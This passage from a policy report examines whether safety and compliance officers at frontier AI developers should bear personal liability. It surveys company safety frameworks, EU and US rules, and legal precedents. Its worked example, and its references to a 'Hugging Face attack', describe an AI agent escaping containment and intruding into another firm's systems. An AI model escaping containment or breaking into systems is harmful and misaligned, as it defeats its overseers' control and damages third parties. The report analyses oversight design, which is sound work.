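The first premise is true of the state safety laws, whose penalties are tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue. But a legislature could raise them. If a developer expects to pay for all the harm it causes, its board has good reason to dismiss executives who take foolish risks or to change how it pays them.

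The second premise explains why the board might need help. Suppose the chief executive owns 1% of the developer and will lose a $200,000 bonus if the precaution delays the test. Refusing the precaution saves the developer $1 million but adds $3.6 million to its expected damages, a net loss of $2.6 million. His share of that loss is only $26,000, far less than his bonus, so he is better off refusing. Now suppose he would also owe a personal fine of $2 million if he refused and the agent got out. With a 10% chance of an intrusion, the fine would cost him $200,000 on average. Together with his $26,000 share of the loss, that is more than the bonus, so he would be better off taking the precaution. If the authorities punished only one such refusal in ten, the fine would have to be about $17.4 million to offset his gain from refusing.

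The board could get the same result by not tying the bonus to the test date. Personal liability is therefore most useful when the company's own incentives are weak. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1993 that the state should punish employees directly when the worst their employer can do to them, usually dismissal, is not enough of a deterrent. A frontier AI developer worth $100 billion would itself have too little to lose from a $1 trillion catastrophe, and larger fines would not help because it could not pay them. Fining its chief executive would probably add little, since most of his fortune is likely to be in company shares that would become worthless anyway, but the prospect of prison would still matter to him.

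### Who pays in the end

A personal fine changes an executive's decision only if he has to pay it himself. When an outsider sues an officer, Delaware law lets the company pay his legal costs, settlements and damages if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was not acting against the company's interests. The chief executive in the worked case probably meets this test, since he was trying to save the company money. In a suit on the company's behalf, the company can pay the officer's legal costs but not the damages.

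Directors' and officers' insurance fills much of the remaining gap. A Delaware company can buy insurance for its directors and officers even against damages that it could not legally pay on their behalf. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final judgment, so defendants have good reason to settle. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a claim over their oversight of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

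In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner measured how well this protection works. They found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies (those who were not also executives) had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. This suggests that lawsuits alone will cost most directors little. The study did not cover executives, who are closer to the decisions and may face more risk.

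Delaware also lets a company's charter remove directors' liability for damages when they were merely careless. Since 2022, a charter has been able to do the same for senior officers, except in suits brought on the company's behalf.

Legislatures can prevent executives from passing some sanctions on to their firm or an insurer. The UK's financial regulators forbid firms from paying their managers' fines or insuring against them. Prison sentences and industry bans cannot be passed on at all. A two-year ban may deter a well-paid chief executive more than any fine a regulator would impose, and it does not require a criminal trial.

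### Finding the person who decided

The chief executive in the worked case refused a written request, so the decision-maker is easy to identify. In real failures, this is often harder. Before the Hugging Face attack, one team at OpenAI had seen warning signs that the responsible leaders did not understand. At least by the company's account, no one person seems to have known the danger and chosen to accept it. A claimant or prosecutor who has to prove what an individual knew could easily fail.

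Under a rule like the one in *Park*, prosecutors only have to identify someone with the power to prevent the failure. That makes proof easy, but it can punish a person who ran a sensible system and was unlucky. A regime like Britain's requires the company to name the responsible person before anything goes wrong, though responsibilities may still overlap. TSB, for example, had divided responsibility for complying with the outsourcing rules between Abarca and another senior manager.

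Tsetis's requirement that executives knew of the risk seems fairer than *Park*, but it gives them a reason to avoid finding out. The chief executive could tell the safety officer to stop putting requests in writing. A duty to take reasonable steps is better because it includes asking questions; the regulator fined Abarca largely for questions he had not asked.

### Evidence that personal liability changes behaviour

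The clearest evidence that people take more care when their own money is at stake comes from a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880, *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran. New state laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Bankers who married later therefore had less of their household's wealth at risk than similar bankers who had married earlier. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich. However, running a small bank is very different from running a frontier developer, and few of these bankers could have bought insurance.

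Evidence on the UK regime is weaker. The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, largely through surveys and interviews. Around 95% of the firms that answered said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the evaluation had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

There has been little enforcement. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. Macfarlanes reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which also enforces the regime, had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. An investigation can frighten a manager even if it ends without a penalty, so the number of fines may understate the regime's effect.

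Researchers have studied Sarbanes-Oxley more closely. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, shortly before the Act made certification permanent. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) compared companies that certified on time with those that did not and found no significant effect on share prices, trading volume or volatility in either group, perhaps because investors already knew which accounts to distrust. Beverly Hirtle (2006) studied the roughly 40 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their share prices rose when they certified. The gains were larger for banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to judge. Hirtle's result is more relevant to frontier developers because their safety is also hard to judge from outside.

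Share prices show whether investors found a signature informative, not whether executives behaved better. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) examined company accounts from 1987 to 2005. After the Act, companies relied less on accounting estimates to improve their reported profits and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods were harder to detect. If executives had to certify a developer's containment systems, the developer might similarly move risky work into activities that the certificate did not cover.

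### Paperwork and excessive caution

Fear of liability can also make executives too careful. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones before and after Sarbanes-Oxley, and found that several measures of risk-taking fell significantly in the United States. The Act also changed rules on audits and board membership, among others, so personal liability may explain only part of the fall. Less risk-taking harms the public if companies abandon useful research, but benefits it if they stop taking risks at other people's expense, like those the chief executive took in the worked case.

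Personal liability may also lead careful people to refuse these jobs, leaving them to people who care less about the danger. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang (2009) studied boards at more than 8,000 American companies around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Board committees met more than twice as often afterwards, and insurance premiums for directors and officers more than doubled. New directors were more likely to be lawyers, financial experts or retired executives, and less likely to be serving executives. Companies could therefore still fill their boards, but they paid more to do so. A frontier developer might have more difficulty, because few people understand its systems well enough to supervise them.

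Executives may also respond by collecting documents that show they took care. The British government proposed in 2025 to halve the burden of the Senior Managers Regime after years of complaints about its administration. But paperwork did not protect Abarca, who had a letter from his supplier and had signed an attestation himself. Executives have less reason to produce such documents for show if the regulator checks the work they describe. To do that, the regulator needs staff who can judge whether an AI developer's containment tests were any good. Officials without that expertise will find it easier to check that the documents were signed.

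## What safety officers and compliance officers in AI companies do

A developer's safety and compliance officers produce most of the documents a regulator would check. The safety officer usually has the harder job, because the evidence about a new model is incomplete, whereas the compliance officer can compare what the company did with what a law or published policy required.

A company can satisfy one officer but not the other. Suppose the developer in the worked case has promised to run three containment tests before each experiment. Its engineers run all three and file the results on time, so the compliance officer has no grounds to object. But none of the tests covers a new tool the agent will have, and the safety officer thinks the agent could use it to escape containment.

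Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that the company finished a round of evaluations three days late. Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk and said its staff had used the time to test the models better. A safety officer might have welcomed the delay, but a compliance officer should still have recorded a breach.

One person can serve as both safety officer and compliance officer, but someone convinced a model is safe will be tempted to interpret an inconvenient promise narrowly.

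### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives much of both jobs to one person. In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, it promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer's safety work includes approving decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer also oversees the policy's implementation, checks major contracts against it, receives reports of breaches and interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear.

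Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

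The officer therefore seems able to block a release by withholding approval. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints, supervises or can dismiss the officer. A chief executive who could replace the officer would probably win most arguments. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to overrule or replace than an ordinary employee, but Kaplan also had a leading role in the research that creates the risk.

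Anthropic has some checks on the officer. Employees can report a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and a complaint about the officer also goes to a board member. At least 200 employees see each final Risk Report without redactions. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic must get an outside opinion on the safety assessment itself only if the trust asks for one, or if the public report omits important information about a model that could automate AI research.

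The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the veto points among the few commitments in the policy that matter, but thinks everything depends on trusting Anthropic because it can change the text whenever it likes. This is slightly too harsh, since the board has to approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The bigger weakness is that ignoring the officer's veto might not break the law unless Anthropic repeats the veto in other documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic says it deals with that law's requirements in documents separate from this policy.

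According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on 30 November in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is good evidence that the company can stop a release, but not that its safety officer could stop one against Amodei's wishes.

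### OpenAI's advisers and board committee

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards for each model the framework covers and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes the final decisions. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". If the developer in the worked case had had such a group, the group could have recommended the precaution and been refused, as the safety officer was.

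The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the framework, the committee can demand reports and the board can reverse a decision. The framework describes a power to intervene, not a routine approval, although TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*, an Italian news report, describes the committee as the final filter that approves or refuses new models. Still, OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025 that the committee could halt a release.

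The committee can use that power only if it learns of a problem in time. The framework promises it "visibility" into OpenAI's processes but does not require anyone to tell it when the chief executive rejects the advisory group's advice. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September, and his technical knowledge should help it ask better questions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

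It is less clear who does the daily work of a safety officer. In August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that, according to the company, its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Jain therefore seems the closest OpenAI has to a single safety officer. Constantin objects that no single team now has a full view of the risks. This is a serious concern because warnings were missed before the Hugging Face attack.

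OpenAI covers legal compliance in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. It lists the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Compliance Officer among the people who may propose changes to it, but gives neither personal responsibility for compliance. The Irish subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but they may have little real power over a test that a related company runs in California.

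These arrangements are changing. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious risk levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The advisory group "may" review the company's conclusions, but OpenAI does not promise that it will. The test in the worked case would probably take place during research, before either review, so the developer would still need someone with authority over individual experiments.

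### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers rely mostly on committees and unnamed managers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model with specified dangerous capabilities only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version mentions three such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company.

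Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 leaves release decisions to senior managers and names no safety officer. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", each responsible for one area such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Outsiders can hold an owner responsible, but the framework does not give owners an express right to stop a release.

| Company | Post or body | Who appoints it | Whom it reports to | Can it stop a release? |
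|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Policy does not state | Policy does not state; shares decisions with the board and trust | Apparently, by withholding approval |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | No, it only advises |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Foundation's board | Foundation's board | Yes |
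| Google DeepMind | Governance councils | Framework does not state | Framework does not state | Yes, for models with specified capabilities |
| Meta | Senior managers | Company management | Framework does not state | Yes, as managers |
| xAI | Risk owners | Company management | Framework does not state | No express power |

OpenAI's committee has the best combination of independence and power, but its members are part-time directors who depend on employees for information. None of the full-time safety posts in the table clearly has both the right to stop a release and protection from the chief executive.

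### What the EU's code and American laws require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all. Under that chapter, a developer has to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

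- **Oversight** goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance**, which means checking that the whole arrangement works, goes to someone like a head of internal audit.

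The code presumes that a developer has allocated responsibility properly if it follows this pattern. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. This excludes a chief science officer who directs research, so Anthropic could not safely rely on someone in Kaplan's position. The code also asks developers to give these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

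This is the most useful outside rule on the subject because it separates the person who wants to run a test from the person who challenges it. But it does not give the challenger a veto, so in the worked case the developer's chief executive could have ignored the advice of an excellent chief risk officer.

American law is vaguer. The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act would have required each large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The final act is modelled on California's SB 53, which has no such clause. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework, but the company decides whether any individual has to answer for them. Even the New York clause would have created only a compliance post, without requiring anyone to judge whether a model was safe.

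### The White House Accord and the three-lines model

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how companies should supervise frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that a company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks whether they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls should monitor what models can do and prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The internal team and the board committee must each ensure that the company fixes any problems found.

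The design resembles the three-lines model, which banks and other large companies use to organise risk management. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version in 2020. In the first line, the people who make and sell the product manage its risks. In the second, specialists in risk and compliance advise those people, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and answers to the board, so that managers cannot suppress its findings.

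| Function | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| First line: teams that build and run models | Ownership | Internal controls |
| Second line: risk specialists | Support and monitoring | Internal team |
| Third line: internal audit | Assurance | Same internal team |
| Outside auditor | Assurance, where appropriate | Required |
| Board | Oversight | Independent committee |

The Accord does not separate the second line from the third. Its internal team checks whether controls operate as intended, which is mostly an auditor's task, and nobody is assigned to judge whether those controls are enough. A developer could therefore comply by checking that its controls work as intended, even if they are inadequate. The reported terms also require the auditor and the board committee to be independent, but not the internal team, which could therefore work for the head of research.

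The duty to fix problems is more promising. If the safety officer's request in the worked case reached the board committee, the committee would have to act on it to honour the Accord, but it might never hear of the request if it stayed in the chief executive's inbox.

The Accord itself creates no legal duties. According to Business Standard, it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company can choose its own. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the text allows for these steps to become law, but only "over time". The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which carries a risk under competition law. Crowell & Moring report that claimants have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Like other voluntary standards, the Accord may still help a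 claimant in a negligence suit, especially against a signatory that never hired the auditor it promised.

### Comparable officers in other industries

EU law has created several posts that deal with similar problems. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the company, checks its compliance and is the regulator's point of contact. A manufacturer of medical devices must have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance", who ensures that the company checks its devices before release, keeps technical documents up to date and reports serious incidents. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU need a compliance function, whose head also ensures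 that the company identifies and reduces the risks its service creates for society.

| | Data protection officer | Medical-device compliance person | Head of platform compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | Relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | Knowledge, experience and ability suited to the job |
| Independence | Takes no instructions on the job; has no conflicting duties; employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it | Employer may not disadvantage the person for doing the job properly | Works separately from operations; removal needs the management body's approval |
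| Reporting line | Highest level of management | Law does not specify | Management body |
| Power to stop the company | None | No express veto, but must ensure checks before release | None, but can warn the management body |

In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined a telecoms company €50,000 for breaking the rule against conflicting duties. The company's data protection officer also ran its compliance, risk management and audit departments, so he would have had to supervise his own decisions. The same reasoning is a strong argument against letting an AI company's safety officer lead the research she assesses.

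Protection from dismissal also matters, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. Three researchers fired by the company wrote to its safety committees that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism. This is the researchers' own account of the dispute, and they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. A rule that protected only a named safety officer would not have protected them, even though such an officer depends on researchers like these for bad news.

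A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, requires Meta to appoint compliance officers for its privacy programme. An independent board committee approves their appointment, and only that committee can remove them, so the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot. He and the officers must separately certify the company's compliance. An AI law could easily copy this arrangement.

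None of these posts comes with an express power to halt the company's work. Legislators could model such a power on EU medicines law, under which a drug maker can't sell a batch until a "qualified person" has checked it against an approved specification and certified it. AI has no comparable specification for a safe model, so this kind of veto suits a compliance officer, who confirms that required tests took place, better than a safety officer, who judges what the results mean.

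### A specimen set of duties

The following set of duties combines features of the posts above, with a few additions for AI. It is original to this report and does not come from any law or company policy. "Committee" means an independent committee of the developer's board.

| Duty | Safety officer | Compliance officer | Power and resources needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Judge the remaining risk before each major training run, dangerous test and release | Check that the company has met its legal duties and public promises at each of these steps | Access to models, logs and incident reports; own staff and budget; computing time for the safety officer's own tests |
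| Record | Write down the evidence, the precautions requested and the response | Keep a list of obligations, breaches and exceptions | A shared record that other managers cannot alter |
| Report upward | Tell the committee within two days if a manager refuses a precaution | Tell the committee about any breach the company has not corrected | Direct access to the committee, without the chief executive present |
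| Escalate outside | Warn the regulator, and anyone in danger, if the committee does not act on a serious risk | File the reports the law requires and correct false ones | Protection from retaliation; an independent lawyer at the company's expense |
| Certify | Sign a statement of the risk, including doubts | Sign a list of the controls checked, including any that are missing | The right to refuse to sign |
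| Halt | Pause a step for up to five working days while the committee decides | Block a step until the company completes a check required by law | Authority over the engineers and a technical means of stopping the work |

The committee should appoint both officers, set their pay and have the sole power to remove them. Neither officer should receive a bonus for releasing a model on time. The safety officer needs enough technical knowledge to challenge the researchers, and the compliance officer needs knowledge of the law and a staff of engineers who can tell whether a control exists. A legislature would have to define a "dangerous test" carefully, or the officers would spend their time on routine experiments.

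Under these duties, the safety officer in the worked case would have paused the test and taken the chief executive's refusal to the committee before the agent could escape. The compliance officer would have seen the refusal in the shared record, so he could not honestly have signed a report that all controls were in place.

The power to halt is likely to be the most controversial of the six, because a cautious officer could delay a lot of useful work. Suppose each five-day pause costs the developer $500,000. When the safety officer is right, the committee orders the $1 million precaution and prevents $3.6 million of expected loss, a gain of $2.6 million before the cost of the pause. The power is worth having if she is right at least one time in five. If a pause cost $2 million, she would have to be right about three times in four. A time limit is therefore better than an indefinite veto,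 though the committee must be able to meet within a few days.

An override is harder to design. If the chief executive could cancel a pause, the safety officer would be only an adviser again, but if nobody could, an officer's mistake could stop an urgent security fix. The committee should be able to lift a pause early, and its members should record their reasons.

The duty to escalate outside the company would need legal support. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the authorities about a substantial danger from such a risk or a violation of the act. The refusal in the worked case may fit neither description, so the safety officer could lose her job for warning the state unless another law protected her. Before the test, there would also have been no one obvious to warn outside government, since nobody knew which firm the agent would attack. The duty would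 be much more useful after the intrusion, because the outside firm would learn whose agent had entered its systems.

A small AI developer might not be able to afford two full-time officers. EU law lets small makers of medical devices use an outside compliance person who is permanently available to them, and a small AI developer could do the same. Hiring an outside safety officer would be riskier, because she would have to know the models well enough to notice what the developer's own tests had missed.

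## Whether safety and compliance officers should be personally liable

None of the three state safety laws for frontier developers punishes an officer who has the power to pause a dangerous test but fails to use it. The best evidence on whether a law should do so comes from finance and cybersecurity, where American authorities have brought cases against a compliance officer at MoneyGram and security officers at Uber and SolarWinds.

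### Three officers and what happened to them

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, which transfers money through outlets worldwide. *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, lists what he later admitted. In April 2007 his fraud department gave him figures on 49 Canadian outlets, which accounted for about 58% of the reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. Four of them, all connected with one man, had drawn 150 complaints. Haider had the final say on closing outlets, but the sales department objected and he left most of the 49 open. He had also organised the work so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government generally did not see the fraud department's figures.

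The US Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN, imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider in December 2014, according to Steptoe. His lawyers argued that the law did not make individuals responsible for a company's failures. The judge disagreed, citing wording that allows penalties on individuals, Thomson Reuters reports. In May 2017, nine years after the period in question, Haider settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at any money-transfer company. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) describes the settlement as apparently FinCEN's largest penalty on an individual.

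Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating a data breach there. He testified to the FTC about the company's security. In 2016 hackers got in again by a similar method and copied the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Judge McKeown (2025) writes in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* that Sullivan and some colleagues then paid the hackers $100,000 and got them to sign an agreement that described the theft as security research. Sullivan approved new statements to the FTC that the company's data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. He also falsely told Uber's next chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

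A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The appeals court did not decide whether his own silence would have been a crime, because Uber had a duty to disclose the breach and he had caused it to break that duty. An officer who hides an AI incident from a federal investigation could therefore be guilty even if the law requires only the company to report. The other charge fits AI incidents poorly because it requires someone to have committed a felony, and perhaps nobody has when an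 AI agent breaks into a server on its own.

Timothy Brown was SolarWinds' vice president in charge of information security in 2020, when hackers widely thought to work for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in one of the company's software updates. He became chief information security officer in January 2021. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and the company, accusing them of overstating to investors how secure SolarWinds was. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) notes that this was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against a chief information security officer. The SEC wanted to fine Brown and bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company, according to CPO Magazine's *SEC Civil Actions Against SolarWinds and Its CISO Dismissed With Prejudice*.

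The judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found that some of the statements were too vague to mislead investors, and that the SEC was using hindsight to criticise what SolarWinds had announced while still investigating the attack. He let the SEC proceed only with its claims about a page on the company's website describing its passwords and access controls. In 2025 the SEC conceded that SolarWinds had followed several of the practices described on that page. It dropped the case that November and cannot bring it again.

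Brown kept his job throughout, but the outcome doesn't fully vindicate him. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to drop the case only to the agency's "discretion", while Tannenbaum and colleagues link it to changed enforcement priorities under a new administration. They also warn that another judge might have seen the same facts differently.

### Duties to report and to sign

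In Britain, some compliance officers can go to prison for failing to report suspected money laundering. Banks, law firms and other businesses that might handle criminal money appoint an officer to receive their employees' suspicions. Employees fulfil their own duty by reporting to this officer, who must then decide whether to tell the National Crime Agency. Under section 331 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the officer commits an offence by not reporting known or suspected money laundering to the agency as soon as practicable. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An officer who suspected nothing can still be guilty if there were reasonable grounds for suspicion. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the court must consider whether the officer followed approved guidance.

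The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires a financial company's highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer to sign its annual statement about compliance with the state's cybersecurity rules. According to the law firm BakerHostetler, a company previously could not certify compliance if it had discovered any shortfall during the year, however minor or quickly fixed. It can now either certify that it complied in all material respects or file an acknowledgment listing the rules it broke and when it will comply. The company must also keep its supporting documents for five years, according to Big I New York's guide for insurance agents, *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*.

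In the worked case, this arrangement would have given the compliance officer an honest alternative to reporting that all controls were in place, and it would have required the chief executive to sign alongside him.

The British officer faces a threat of punishment, whereas European Union law forbids employers to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job. Official EU guidance adds that the company, not the officer, is responsible for breaches of data protection law. The two approaches are compatible, because a law can protect an officer from her employer and still punish her for lying to a regulator.

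### Deceit, obstruction, neglect and bad outcomes

These examples involve different grounds for liability. Deceit means making a statement the officer knows is false. Obstruction means interfering with an official inquiry by lying or hiding evidence. Neglect means failing to perform an assigned task. An officer could also be liable because something went wrong in her area, even if she had done her job well.

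The cases most clearly support liability for obstruction. Sullivan knew about the investigation, had testified in it and then helped hide the truth from investigators. His conviction also supports liability for deceit, because he approved false statements. Brown's case shows how hard deceit can be to prove when a company describes its safeguards in general terms and follows some of them.

Haider's case supports liability for neglect, but only in narrow circumstances. He had specific evidence, the authority to act on it and more than a year to do so. He also settled, so no court decided whether an officer with less evidence, authority or time would be liable.

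None of the three cases supports liability for a bad outcome. The SolarWinds attack was one of the most serious cyberattacks in American history, yet the SEC's attempt to hold Brown liable for misleading investors failed. Liability for bad outcomes should also be rejected for a practical reason: almost every careful officer would eventually be liable. In the worked case, one test in 100 ends in an intrusion even with the precaution. An officer who approved 50 such tests a year, all with the precaution, would have about a 39% chance of at least one intrusion in her first year and a 92% chance within five years.

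### The New York City Bar's framework

Compliance officers worry most about liability for neglect, because they may not know in advance what a regulator will think they should have done. The New York City Bar Association's *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2023) proposes non-binding factors for the SEC to consider before charging a compliance officer. The framework, which the association wrote with three industry groups, argues for a slightly higher standard for charging compliance officers than for charging firms or their other staff.

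For what it calls a "wholesale failure", the association would want the SEC to establish that:

- the officer made no good-faith effort to do the job;
- the failure concerned a central part of the compliance programme;
- it lasted for some time, or the officer had several chances to correct it;
- it broke a specific obligation on which the SEC had already issued rules or guidance;
- something made it worse, such as an earlier warning from the SEC.

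The SEC would charge an officer who took part in a fraud while doing compliance work only if she had "added value" to it, for example by helping the others avoid detection. For obstruction, it would look for signs such as repeated false statements or a refusal to cooperate when confronted. It would count in an officer's favour if she had lacked resources or authority, had made voluntary disclosures and cooperated, or had proposed or carried out policies in good faith.

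The framework gives sensible results in the three cases, although only Brown's involved the SEC. Haider had authority and repeated chances to act. Sullivan repeatedly made false statements about the matter under investigation. The case against Brown, whose employer had done much of what it advertised, would have looked doubtful from the start.

It would need changes for AI. Regulators have published almost no guidance on how to judge whether a frontier model is safe, so a safety officer could rarely meet the condition about existing rules. That protection is fair when experts disagree, but it should not extend to an officer who ignored her own company's written procedure. The "added value" criterion also needs care, because if a developer cannot run a test without the compliance officer's signature, a false signature always adds value, even if the officer did nothing else.

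### What officers know and what they can do

Supporters of personal liability can argue that it should lead to more honest safety reports and fewer reckless releases. In their view, safety and compliance officers know more about a company's dangers than any regulator does, and outsiders have more reason to believe a safety report when the officers who sign it risk their own money or careers. Officers can also point to their liability when colleagues want to release a model quickly.

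The claim about knowledge is largely true, but an officer who knows about a danger may not be able to remove it. The City Bar Association complains that the law makes compliance officers responsible for something that depends on "other human beings whom the CCO cannot control". NSCP (2023), the compliance officers' own professional body, reports from surveys that many firms treat compliance as a cost and give it too little support, money or authority. In the worked case, the safety officer knew about the danger but the chief executive controlled the $1 million, so punishing the safety officer would put pressure on the wrong person.

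Holding the officer personally liable could also help the executive escape blame. A company under investigation has an interest in blaming the officer whose name is on the report. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that the hackers had signed the agreement, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick. The case shows how responsibility can end up with the person who handled the documents, though it doesn't prove scapegoating, because Kalanick could have known about the payment without knowing what Sullivan was telling the FTC. NSCP proposes that regulators examine the whole firm before they consider charging its compliance officer. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule and first determine who refused the money or set the deadline.

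### Whether a signature is worth more at personal risk

Outsiders learn something from a signature only if the signer expects to lose more by signing falsely than by refusing to sign. Suppose the compliance officer in the worked case would lose his job if he refused, which would cost him $200,000, and there is a one-in-five chance that a false report will come to light. A fine would have to exceed $1 million to outweigh the gain from lying. A three-year ban from a job that pays $400,000 a year would cost him up to $1.2 million, which is just enough. If he could earn half as much in another field, the ban would cost him only $600,000 and would not be enough by itself. A possible criminal conviction would probably matter more to him than a fine or a ban.

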